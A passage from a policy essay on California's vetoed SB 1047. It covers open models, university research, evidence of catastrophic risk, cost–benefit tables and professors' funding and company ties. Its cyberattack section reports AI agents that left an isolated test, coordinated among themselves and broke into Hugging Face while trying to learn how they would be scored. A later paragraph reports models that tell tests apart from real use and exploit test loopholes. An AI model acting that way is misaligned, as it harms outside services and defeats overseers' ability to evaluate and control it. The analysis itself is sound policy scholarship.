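Several things would have reduced the effect. Liability would have required a failure to take reasonable care, so a company whose tests showed that its model was far from dangerous would have had a good defence. Ordinary negligence law already applied to publishers, so only the increase in their risk matters. The bill would have increased that risk by letting the Attorney General sue and seek fines, and by setting out written duties that a suit could be based on. For violations of the bill, its ban on contract terms that shift liability would also have overridden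 the disclaimers that open licences usually contain. But those disclaimers bind only people who accept the licence, so they would not have stopped the victims of an attack from suing anyway.

Supporters also argued that the bill was meant to make developers withhold some models. In his reply to Li, Bengio wrote that people were using an open model to generate child sexual abuse material on a massive scale, against its terms of use. SB 1047 would not have covered that harm, but Bengio used it to show that a developer cannot take back a model once it is published. He said that for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, complying with the bill should be more than "a trivial box-checking exercise". He also thought that a democratic process should decide how much risk was acceptable, not whichever company was "most reckless or overconfident".

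Bengio's argument is a good reason to hold back dangerous models, but it does not address opponents' worry that nervous companies would hold back harmless ones too. The bill also did not quite deliver the democratic process he wanted, because companies would still have decided whether to publish each model, and a court would have judged the decision only after a lawsuit.

### What universities study

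How much the bill would have harmed universities depends on how much they need covered models, since it gave companies no reason to hold back smaller ones. In July 2024, two weeks before Li's article, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest Llama model. Meta reported that training it took 3.8×10^25 operations, a little over a third of the bill's threshold. The bill would therefore have exempted the leading open model from an American company, along with all smaller models.

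University researchers can't easily work with models of that size. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes in the usual format. That is more than the combined memory of the eight H100 chips in a standard server, and training the model takes much more memory than running it.

Two projects from January 2025 are more typical of university research, and both came from the research groups of people who had opposed the bill. Ion Stoica's Sky Computing Lab at Berkeley released Sky-T1, a model that solves mathematics and coding problems by reasoning step by step, and reported that it cost less than $450 to train. A Stanford-led team that included Li published s1, a similar model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples in 26 minutes using 16 chips. Both teams started with an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about 32 billion weights. By the usual rule of thumb,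 training that model took only about a thirtieth of the computing power in the bill's threshold.

These projects support half of Li's argument. University researchers do depend on models that companies give away, and neither team could have trained its starting model on its budget. But neither needed a model covered by the bill. Two examples can't represent all academic AI research, and researchers who study the dangers of the most advanced systems have more reason to want the largest models. They would have borne most of the loss if companies had stopped releasing models that large.

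The exemption would have covered more powerful models over time, because computation was getting cheaper and the state agency could not lower the $100 million floor. R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, a June 2024 letter from opponents, called the bill a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". But a model with the computing power of 2024's best would eventually have been exempt, whatever the agency did with the operations threshold. Universities might have stayed a few years behind the frontier under the bill, but they would still have been able to advance past the 2024 level.

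Developers outside the United States also showed that good open models could be trained cheaply. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V3, which competed with leading closed models, and put the computing cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and staff, but even several times as much would have been far below $100 million. Universities could have used DeepSeek's models with or without SB 1047. This weakens Li's prediction of a "death knell" for academic AI. It should also concern the bill's supporters, because the bill's duties would not have applied to this capable model, which anyone can download.

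Companies have published many open models since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but that doesn't show what would have happened if he had signed it. Experience under SB 53, the narrower law he signed in September 2025, doesn't show this either, because SB 53 has no shutdown duty and doesn't make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care over copies that strangers have modified. A company that kept publishing its weights under SB 53 might have stopped under SB 1047. If a company did stop, the reason might simply be that selling access makes more money.

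## Was the evidence of catastrophic risk strong enough to legislate?

SB 1047 could have been worth passing even if universities lost some open models, provided it made a catastrophe much less likely. When the Legislature voted in August 2024, no AI model had caused harm anywhere near the size the bill described, so legislators had to rely on predictions. Academics disagreed about how good those predictions needed to be. Some wanted rules in place before any disaster, while others wanted researchers to measure the danger first. Both groups included Berkeley professors, and the computer scientist Dawn Song belonged to both.

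### Acting before the harm

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) made the academic case for acting early. *Science* published it on 20 May 2024, the day before the State Senate passed SB 1047, but the paper did not mention the bill. Five of its 25 authors worked at Berkeley (Russell, Song, Pieter Abbeel, Trevor Darrell and Anca Dragan) and none at Stanford. Of those five, only Russell signed either of the September letters to Newsom.

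The group admitted that nobody knew when AI systems would outperform people at most kinds of mental work, but thought it could happen within this decade or the next. They argued that the costs of being unprepared "far outweigh those of premature preparation". Governments had taken decades to confront climate change, and the group feared that decades would be too long for AI.

Like some of the bill's critics, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" questioned whether tests could show a model to be safe. It concluded that developers should carry the burden of proof and present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep the risk within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices already do.

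"Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress" proposed requirements that take effect automatically when models reach certain capabilities and relax if progress slows, since an early rule could otherwise turn out to be too strict. SB 1047 had a cruder trigger, based on computing operations and dollars, which measure the size of a training run and are only a rough indication of what the model can do.

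The weakest step in the argument is the claim about costs, because Bengio and his co-authors did not estimate what it would cost to prepare too early or too late. Those costs depend on how likely a catastrophe is and how much an early rule would help.

### Measuring the risk first

The other group wanted policy to start from marginal risk, the extra danger a model creates. A model that repeats what anyone can find with a search engine adds almost no danger, but one that can work out why an amateur's experiment keeps failing may add a lot.

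Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a method for judging open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Work out how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Do the same for the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence of what publishing the weights adds.
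5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The method helped to explain why the added risk was low in some cases. For misuse such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was not good enough to tell how large the added risk was. This gap in the evidence did not favor either people who thought the risk was small or people who thought it was large.

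In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) asked for the same kind of comparison across all AI policy. Six of the 17 authors were from Stanford, including Fei-Fei Li and the computer scientist Percy Liang, and two were from Berkeley, Song and Ion Stoica. Stoica had signed the letter asking for a veto, and Li had argued against the bill in *Fortune*. Song had signed neither letter.

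The proposal is dated 24 September 2024, five days before the veto. It cites SB 1047 as an example of a debate without agreed evidence, but does not ask Newsom to reject the bill. It says that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard", but it defines neither phrase. Readers could call SB 1047 highly committal because of its liability provisions and its ban on unreasonably risky releases, or disagree because it required no licence.

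In the proposal, Bommasani's group expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future. They wanted an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests with reports of actual misuse, and a blueprint that matched conditions, such as a particular capability, to policy responses. The blueprint resembled the automatic triggers that Bengio and his co-authors had recommended in May. But Bengio's group wanted governments to enact the triggers straight away, while Bommasani's wanted the research and policy communities to work out the conditions and responses together first.

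*Science* published a revised version in July 2025. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* lists 20 authors: the original 17, Jennifer Chayes, who led Berkeley's computing college, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. The revised version was much more favorable to legislation. It recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, encourage testing before release, and protect outside researchers from legal threats. It also warned that the tobacco industry had used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. By then, a state report that Newsom had initiated when he vetoed SB 1047 had adopted the evidence-based approach.

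### Compared with what?

SB 1047 had its own marginal-risk test. In the spring of 2024, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the bill counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The final text kept a version of the test in its exception for public information. So both sides accepted that the comparison mattered. The bill would have had the developer make it before release, and a court might have checked it after a disaster, whereas the proposal would have had researchers make it before the Legislature committed itself.

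They also had to choose a baseline. Bommasani and colleagues compared AI with existing technologies such as search engines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing a new open model with both existing tools and companies' closed models. That baseline rises with every release. If ten successive models each raised a criminal's chance of success by 10% over the previous model, each would look nearly harmless, but together they would multiply the chance by about 2.6.

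SB 1047 partly avoided this problem, because its exception did not apply to information that people could get only from other covered models. California's later law, SB 53, avoids more of it. According to the copy in AGORA's database of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), information counts as public only if a source other than a foundation model provides it, whatever the model's size.

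### The reply

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (February 2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell responded to the 2024 proposal by arguing that a government that waits for strong evidence may prevent itself from getting any. Krueger had also co-written the May 2024 *Science* paper.

Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. There is also no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues think those successes contributed to engineers neglecting the warnings.

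They then distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule about nutrition labels is a process rule. They accepted that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but thought it was a reason to adopt process rules quickly, since those cost less and produce the missing information.

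Most of SB 1047 was process regulation in this sense. At least eight of the 15 process rules that Casper and colleagues recommended resemble duties in the bill, including risk assessments, incident reports, whistleblower protection and letting courts compare one company's safety documents with another's. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was a substantive rule. Their argument therefore supports most of the bill, but it doesn't settle whether the ban was justified, which was the part that worried publishers of open models most.

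The bill's duties would have produced some of the evidence that Bommasani's group wanted. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) required each developer to send the Attorney General a yearly assessment of the critical harms its model might reasonably cause, and of the risk that its safety protocol would not prevent them. It did not require the developer to publish these assessments or its test records. Outside researchers were guaranteed only the redacted protocols and audit reports, so they might have learned much less than the state's lawyers.

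If the tests were as unreliable as the University of California critics believed, even the state's lawyers would have learned little from them. Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest for duties that don't depend on testing, such as reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

### A break-even example

A calculation with illustrative figures shows where the two sides differed. Suppose a rule costs $10 million a year and guards against a harm that would cost $500 million, the smallest financial loss that the bill treated as critical. The rule breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of that harm by two percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 3, because 2 percent of $500 million is $10 million. If the probability was only 1 percent to begin with, even a rule that worked perfectly would cost more than it saved.

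The table shows how many percentage points a rule must cut from the yearly probability of a catastrophe to break even. The last row corresponds to 10,000 deaths valued at $10 million each, somewhat less than US agencies usually assume for a life.

| Size of the harm | Rule costs $2 million a year | $10 million a year | $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$500 million** | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| **$5 billion** | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 |
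| **$100 billion** | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Supporters of the bill were thinking of the bottom rows, where a catastrophe would kill thousands of people and a rule is worth having even if it prevents one only once in 10,000 years. Russell and his co-authors also worried about people permanently losing control of AI, a harm that has no sensible price. This makes the argument for acting early strong but hard to limit, because almost any rule passes the test if the harm is large enough, however little anyone knows about the probability. That is a good reason to ask for evidence about the probability before legislating.

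Opponents would also put the cost much higher. An audit and some paperwork might cost a company a few million dollars. But if the rule led companies to withhold open models worth $90 million a year to universities and startups, the total cost in the example would rise from $10 million to $100 million. To justify that cost, the rule would have to cut the probability of a $500 million harm by 20 percentage points.

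In 2024, the main gap in the evidence was the probability of a catastrophe. The hedge fund Bridgewater Associates said in November 2026 that it was managing money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economy-disrupting attack within a year, according to 72news.ru's *Состояние Хуанга выросло на 33 млрд долларов после возвращения в Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report based on Axios. At those odds, a $10 million rule would pay for itself if it removed about 6 percent of the risk of a $500 million loss. But Bridgewater's estimate isn't limited to attacks that depend on a model SB 1047 would have covered.

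Even a high probability of harm would not justify a rule that did little to reduce it. Suppose the yearly chance of a harm is 5 percent, half of the attackers who could cause it would use covered models, and the bill's duties would stop a fifth of those. The rule would cut the probability by half a percentage point. That would prevent expected losses of $2.5 million a year from a $500 million harm and $25 million a year from a $5 billion one, so a rule costing $10 million a year would be justified only for the larger harm.

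The August amendments made it more doubtful that the bill would prevent catastrophic harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* says they let the Attorney General sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already happened, and that this significantly reduced the bill's protective power. That overstates the change, since court orders were still available. But the largest fines would have come too late to prevent harm except by deterring companies beforehand.

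The calculation also leaves out learning, the benefit that Casper and colleagues cared about most. Suppose a strict rule would cost $100 million a year and would save $300 million a year if the danger is real, but nothing if it isn't. A legislature that thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the danger is real should reject the rule, because its expected saving is only $75 million a year. Now suppose a $10 million reporting rule would reveal within a year whether the danger is real. The legislature could then adopt the strict rule only if it was needed, for an expected gain of $50 million in every later year. The reporting rule would be worth its cost even if it never prevented an attack, provided the reports actually revealed the truth.

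### The biology trial

The best experiment on marginal risk so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. To measure what AI adds to the internet, the researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models, with the companies' safety filters for dangerous requests switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone.

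Four people with AI models (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) completed the core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes, the trial's results were compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or making them more than two and a half times as high.

Other measures slightly favoured the AI group. It had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants had trouble getting accurate help with the harder tasks because the models often produced wrong genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

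Models that beat experts on written biology tests gave novices little help with lab work. This fits the critics' view better than the supporters', and it also supports the critics' suspicion of capability tests. But a trained biologist might gain more, or less, than these novices did. The volunteers also used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026.

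Both sides in the dispute over evidence can cite the trial. Researchers ran it without any law requiring it, so they can produce evidence without regulation. But the results came out about six months after the trial ended, when companies had already replaced the models.

### Cyberattacks and autonomous agents

The evidence about hacking has moved much further towards the bill's supporters. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under the company's safety rules. In the 2025 version of those rules, a model could reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI was rating its own product, and the rating measures what the model can do, not how much it adds to what skilled attackers can do with other tools.

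Two months earlier, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, during a test of their hacking skills. METR (August 2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

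*Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the breach also involved four other public services. OpenAI later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but still considered Hugging Face the most severe case, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. These reports make it hard to maintain, as Lemley did in 2024, that people who worried about rogue AI were mostly mistaking fluent text for intelligence.

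If OpenAI's models were large and expensive enough to be covered, the breach would probably have been a safety incident under SB 1047, and OpenAI would have had to report it to the Attorney General. The ban on risky releases would not have helped, because it exempted reasonable evaluation, and the agents were being evaluated. The relevant duties would have been those that applied before training, such as cybersecurity protections and the ability to shut a model down.

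People are also using AI to attack infrastructure. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes a wave of attacks on basic utilities. In November, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026). Britain's cyber agency thinks ransomware attackers are highly likely to use AI-powered malware against the country's infrastructure before 2028 (EconoTimes, *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure*, 2026).

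It is less clear how much of the rise in attacks is due to AI. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, tracked about 1,500 extortion attacks in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. The growth began before AI tools were widespread, and none of the incidents its researchers analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI, according to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times analysis. Robert Lee, who runs the security company Dragos, told the Financial Times that the threat was "not as bad as people want to imagine" but worse than most people realise.

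### Has a critical harm happened?

The bill's definition of critical harm is the obvious test of its supporters' predictions. No confirmed AI attack clearly meets it, but one theft needs a closer look. *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026), a Financial Times article, lists the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance among the year's hacks.

| Event in 2026 | Part of the definition it comes closest to | Would it count? |
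|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face** | Crime by a model with limited human oversight | Apparently not. The conduct fits, but there is no public sign of a $500 million loss |
| **Attacks on Swiss infrastructure** | Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Probably not. The bill counted infrastructure only if losing it would seriously harm California |
| **Theft from Binance** | Crime by a model with limited human oversight, or a comparably grave harm | Only if a covered model caused or materially enabled it |

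The Binance theft was more than 12 times the bill's financial threshold, but investigators would still have to establish whether the thieves used AI, whether that AI was a covered model, and whether it contributed materially or only saved them time.

The absence of a clear case would not be reassuring anyway. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe were 5 percent, two years would pass without one about nine times in ten. Two years without a catastrophe are good evidence against a yearly probability of 50 percent, but they barely help distinguish 5 percent from 1 percent, the difference that mattered in the break-even example.

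### What would settle the question

The information available in 2024 was enough to justify the bill's reporting duties and whistleblower protections, which would have cost little and produced evidence whichever side was right. The case for the release ban was weaker because it depended on probabilities nobody had measured and tests experts did not trust. Events since then have strengthened the case for rules about hacking and autonomous agents much more than for rules about biological weapons.

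A larger biology trial with current models would help most with the question about weapons. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 300 people per group, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for a four-in-five chance of detecting that AI doubles the rate. A second trial would have to recruit people with some training, who are more likely to succeed and probably more dangerous.

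For cyberattacks, the most useful evidence would come from investigating large incidents. Investigators would need to find out which model the attackers used, what it did for them, and whether they could have managed with an older model or ordinary hacking tools. Companies have most of the records, so the law would probably have to require them to share those records.

Developers could also publish marginal-risk comparisons for every major model. Two years after Bommasani and colleagues asked for such comparisons, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most model evaluations still do not make them systematically. It also warns that testing has become harder because leading models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. If that continues, better measurement may not be possible for the most capable models, and legislators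 will have to decide who bears the risk of being wrong.

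## Research missions, funding and company ties at the two universities

In 2024, experts who read the same limited evidence reached opposite conclusions about SB 1047, and people on each side accused the other of having something to gain. Jan Alberts, who signed the *Open Letter* asking for a veto, told Newsom that supporters of the bill had set up companies to profit from it. Supporters pointed to Fei-Fei Li's startup and its investors. Public records show what the professors studied, who paid for their research and which companies they had a stake in. These facts can't establish why anyone took a position, but they make some explanations less plausible than others.

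### Why the two centres exist

Stuart Russell launched CHAI at Berkeley in August 2016 to work on aligning AI systems with what people want. One of its methods is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour instead of following a goal written by a programmer. Other planned topics included how a machine should handle vague ideas such as "health", and what it should do when people are inconsistent or want different things.

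Most of the money for Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, whose main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) reports that it gave $5,555,550. According to its grant announcement, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), the funder wanted to establish AI safety as an academic field and considered Russell more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of his seniority it knew of. It estimated a 50 percent chance that, within two years, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

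Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources for his own research and his students, most of it spread over ten years, and he did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. CHAI therefore probably would not exist, or at least would not have started in 2016, without one donor that had already made AI risk a priority. Russell was concerned about AI risk before the grant, and in 2014 he wrote a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists warning that people were not taking the risks of advanced AI seriously enough.

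HAI, which Stanford launched in March 2019, has a much broader mission, which is to improve the human condition through AI research, education and policy. It funds faculty in all seven of Stanford's schools. Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a surgical robot that uses less force on tissue, a system for monitoring patients with diabetes, and a social media feed that reduced political animosity among nearly 2,000 Americans. Li led the institute with the philosopher John Etchemendy and the computer scientist James Landay. Surya Ganguli, the Stanford professor who signed the veto letter, was an associate director.

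HAI also does some work on severe risks. Its Center for Research on Foundation Models built a test of AI hacking skills, and the Stanford Center for AI Safety is an HAI research partner. HAI senior fellow Rob Reich took leave in April 2024 to advise the federal government's AI Safety Institute. But people come to HAI for many reasons, while most come to CHAI because they think advanced AI could be dangerous, so the two groups were likely to react differently to SB 1047.

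### Who pays, and what they get

Open Philanthropy kept funding CHAI. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* (2019), from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, records $200,000 for graduate and postdoctoral research. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) records a January 2021 renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year.

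More money reached CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university researchers. Andrew Critch, one of the Berkeley signers of the letter supporting the bill, co-founded BERI. Open Philanthropy gave BERI three grants for work with CHAI: $705,000 for researchers and other support, $1,126,160 for a computing cluster and its part-time administrator, and $500,000 for interns. These and the direct grants total about $20 million since 2016. BERI also received earlier support.

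HAI is far larger than CHAI. Its income from September 2023 to August 2024 was $39.1 million, about sixteen times the yearly average of CHAI's renewal grant, although CHAI also has other funders. Gifts and "other income" made up 82 percent of the total, endowment payouts 11 percent, and sponsored research 7 percent. The proportions have hardly changed. Gifts supplied 84 percent of the $17.8 million in Stanford HAI's (2021) accounts, and gifts and other income supplied 83.5 percent of the $36.2 million it received in its 2025 financial year.

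These accounts don't show how much of the money came from companies, only what companies were asked to pay for membership. Stanford HAI's *Founding Members Program* lists Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM and Wells Fargo as founding members, at a price of $5 million a year for three years. In return, each company gets places for visiting scholars, briefings on AI policy and an $800,000 allowance to spend on research or other Stanford programmes. By 2025 the allowance had grown to $1,155,000 a year, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Founding Members Program*, and companies could use it for work that matched their own priorities.

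A cheaper membership cost $1 million a year. Under Stanford HAI's *Corporate Affiliate Program*, a company could direct $550,000 of that to a research area or a named professor's lab. Accenture was an early member, and AIwire (2022) quoted Li welcoming it. American Express, LVMH, PwC, SAP and the Korean conglomerate Hanwha joined in 2023–24. By 2026, Stanford HAI's *Industry* also listed memberships for $350,000 and $75,000.

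Under Stanford HAI's *Fundraising Policy*, donors cannot decide which topics researchers pursue, block publication or own the results, and HAI discloses every corporate gift. The institute also intends any software from its affiliate programme to be open source. These measures protect well against a company suppressing a finding. They do less to stop companies influencing which research advances, because a company that can choose which lab to support can favour the work it likes.

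CHAI has a similar problem, since Open Philanthropy also chose a subject and a professor. A CHAI researcher who decided that AI risk was negligible would be free to say so, but it's hard to imagine the centre would have received $12 million to study that conclusion.

IBM co-founded an association that campaigned against the bill, and Google objected to it. Both companies were paying members of HAI, where Li and Ganguli held leading positions. HAI took no position on the bill. Its rules gave neither company control over what the two professors published, and neither professor needed HAI's permission to speak.

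### Li's campaign for public computing

Li's concern about university research predates the bill. HAI proposed a national AI research resource in 2019, in the month it opened. Stanford HAI (2022) counted progress on this "National Research Cloud" among its achievements for 2020–21, and HAI published a detailed plan in October 2021. Russell Wald co-wrote the plan, according to Stanford HAI's *Russell Wald*. The idea became the CREATE AI Act, a federal bill that Congress had not passed when Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In October 2023 Li hosted a seminar on the subject with Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress from Silicon Valley.

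HAI's spending shows why its leaders wanted public money. In 2023–24 it gave Stanford researchers $1.8 million in cloud computing credits, funded by gifts from Microsoft and Google. That is less than 2 percent of the computing cost of the cheapest model the bill would have covered. Academics who wanted to train such a model would need a government or a company to pay for it.

This helps explain Li's warning that a publicly funded university model might one day fall under SB 1047. By August 2024 she had been asking for that funding for five years, beginning well before she had a startup. Her objection also reflected an institutional interest, since Stanford would have been an obvious user of a national computing resource. So would Berkeley, where CHAI had needed a private grant to buy its cluster.

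### Company ties among the opponents

Li's company, World Labs, builds models that generate and reason about three-dimensional worlds. In mid-September 2024, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision, World Labs announced that it had raised $230 million. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported this figure alongside Li's opposition. The investors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm and a leading opponent of the bill. Two of the firm's partners and the chief technology officer of its cryptocurrency arm signed the veto letter.

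The bill would probably not have affected World Labs directly for some time. To train a covered model, the company would have had to spend over $100 million on computing, more than 43 percent of everything it had raised. Andreessen Horowitz had a wider interest, because it also invested in other AI companies, including Black Forest Labs, which publishes open image models. Seven people from Black Forest Labs signed the veto letter. Li does not seem to have replied publicly to the charge that she had a conflict of interest.

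The Berkeley professors who led the veto letter had closer ties to the open-model business. Ion Stoica co-founded Databricks, a data and AI company, and Anyscale, which sells software for running AI programs across many computers. Matei Zaharia also co-founded Databricks and is its chief technology officer. Joseph Gonzalez co-founded Turi, a machine-learning company that Apple bought in 2016, and RunLLM, which makes AI assistants for technical support.

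In March 2024, Databricks released DBRX, an open model that reportedly cost about $10 million, a tenth of the minimum for the bill to apply. The company could have kept publishing models of that size without any duties under the bill. But it also helps customers adapt and run other companies' open models, including Meta's Llama 3. If the bill had led Meta to stop publishing its models, Databricks could have lost some of that business. Its interest was therefore in the bill's indirect effect, which its founders' letter also warned about.

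Andrew Ng runs AI Fund, which he started in 2018 with $175 million to build new AI companies, and he joined Amazon's board in April 2024. AI Fund's companies mostly make applications, and Ng asked California to regulate applications instead of the underlying technology. That would have put the burden on companies like his own, which counts against the theory that he acted out of financial self-interest, though his companies also benefit from cheap open models.

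Mark Lemley has defended Meta and Stability AI against copyright lawsuits over the data they used to train their models. He was representing Meta, which opposed SB 1047, when he criticised the bill in September 2024. Both companies publish open models, but his work for them concerned copyright, which the bill did not address. He dropped Meta as a client in January 2025 in protest at Mark Zuckerberg's conduct, but said he still thought the company was right about copyright.

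The signatures on the veto letter omit most of these ties. Stoica, Zaharia and Gonzalez gave only their Berkeley posts. Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University without mentioning that he was also Meta's chief AI scientist. All four would have looked like independent academics to a governor's aide reading the list, though none of these ties was secret and the form may have had room for only one job.

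### Company ties among the supporters

Dan Hendrycks had the most direct financial interest among the bill's supporters. He co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing AI models and protecting them from misuse, and the bill's testing and audit requirements could have brought the company customers. When opponents pointed this out in July 2024, Hendrycks gave up his shares and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly paid him one dollar a year as a safety adviser.

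Hendrycks's divestment removed his financial stake, but his reputation, like that of anyone who campaigns for a law, was still tied to the bill. The divestment also doesn't show that the investors had worse motives, since a founder can give away shares in a new company more easily than a venture capital firm can sell its whole portfolio.

Hany Farid, one of the four Berkeley professors who supported the bill, co-founded GetReal, which detects deepfakes. SB 1047 did not cover deepfakes, so it gave his company no obvious advantage. Gary Marcus had also founded an AI company but had already sold it to Uber.

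CHAI has an indirect link to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy, which has funded both CHAI and the Center for AI Safety. Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy, was an early investor in Anthropic. Anthropic would very likely have had to comply with SB 1047. It lobbied successfully to soften the bill and then, as Brice reported, declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version. Supporters and opponents of the bill could each use these ties to build a conspiracy theory, but the theories would contradict each other.

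### Berkeley and the AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023 with more than 50 founding members and collaborators. The Alliance published statements against SB 1047 in May 2024 and again while Newsom was deciding whether to sign the bill. It lists the University of California, Berkeley, and Anyscale, Stoica's company, among its founding members and collaborators. Stanford is not on that list, but IBM also had ties to Stanford as a founding member of HAI.

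The AI Alliance's objections were about open models. It argued in May that the cost of complying might discourage companies from publishing models that smaller companies build on. It cited Databricks and Llama 3 as examples of its members' achievements. Meta, which publishes Llama, had an obvious interest in the question.

Berkeley's membership in the Alliance seems to have had little influence on its professors, four of whom asked Newsom to sign the bill. Cornell was also a member, and two of its professors, Lionel Levine and Bart Selman, signed the letter supporting the bill.

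### Four explanations

Twelve professors at the two universities took clear public positions on the bill. The table lists each professor's position, field and company ties in 2024. A dash means only that the person is not widely known for a tie to an AI company.

| Professor | University | Position | Main field | Company tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stuart Russell** | Berkeley | For | AI and its control | – |
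| **Bin Yu** | Berkeley | For | Statistics | – |
| **Hany Farid** | Berkeley | For | Image forensics | GetReal |
| **AnnaLee Saxenian** | Berkeley | For | Regional economies | – |
| **Ion Stoica** | Berkeley | Against | Computer systems | Databricks, Anyscale |
| **Matei Zaharia** | Berkeley | Against | Computer systems | Databricks |
| **Joseph Gonzalez** | Berkeley | Against | Machine-learning systems | RunLLM |
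| **Ben Recht** | Berkeley | Against | Machine learning | – |
| **Fei-Fei Li** | Stanford | Against | Computer vision | World Labs |
| **Andrew Ng** | Stanford | Against | Machine learning | AI Fund, Amazon |
| **Surya Ganguli** | Stanford | Against | Neuroscience, theory of AI | – |
| **Mark Lemley** | Stanford | Against | Technology law | Meta and Stability AI, as clients |

Assuming that Berkeley professors supported the bill and Stanford professors opposed it gives the right position for eight of the twelve. Guessing that all twelve opposed it would also be right eight times, so knowing their university doesn't improve the prediction. The explanation fails for Stoica, Zaharia, Gonzalez and Recht. It also fits poorly with the bill's contents, which gave Berkeley more to gain than Stanford because the state was to try to place the CalCompute cluster within the University of California.

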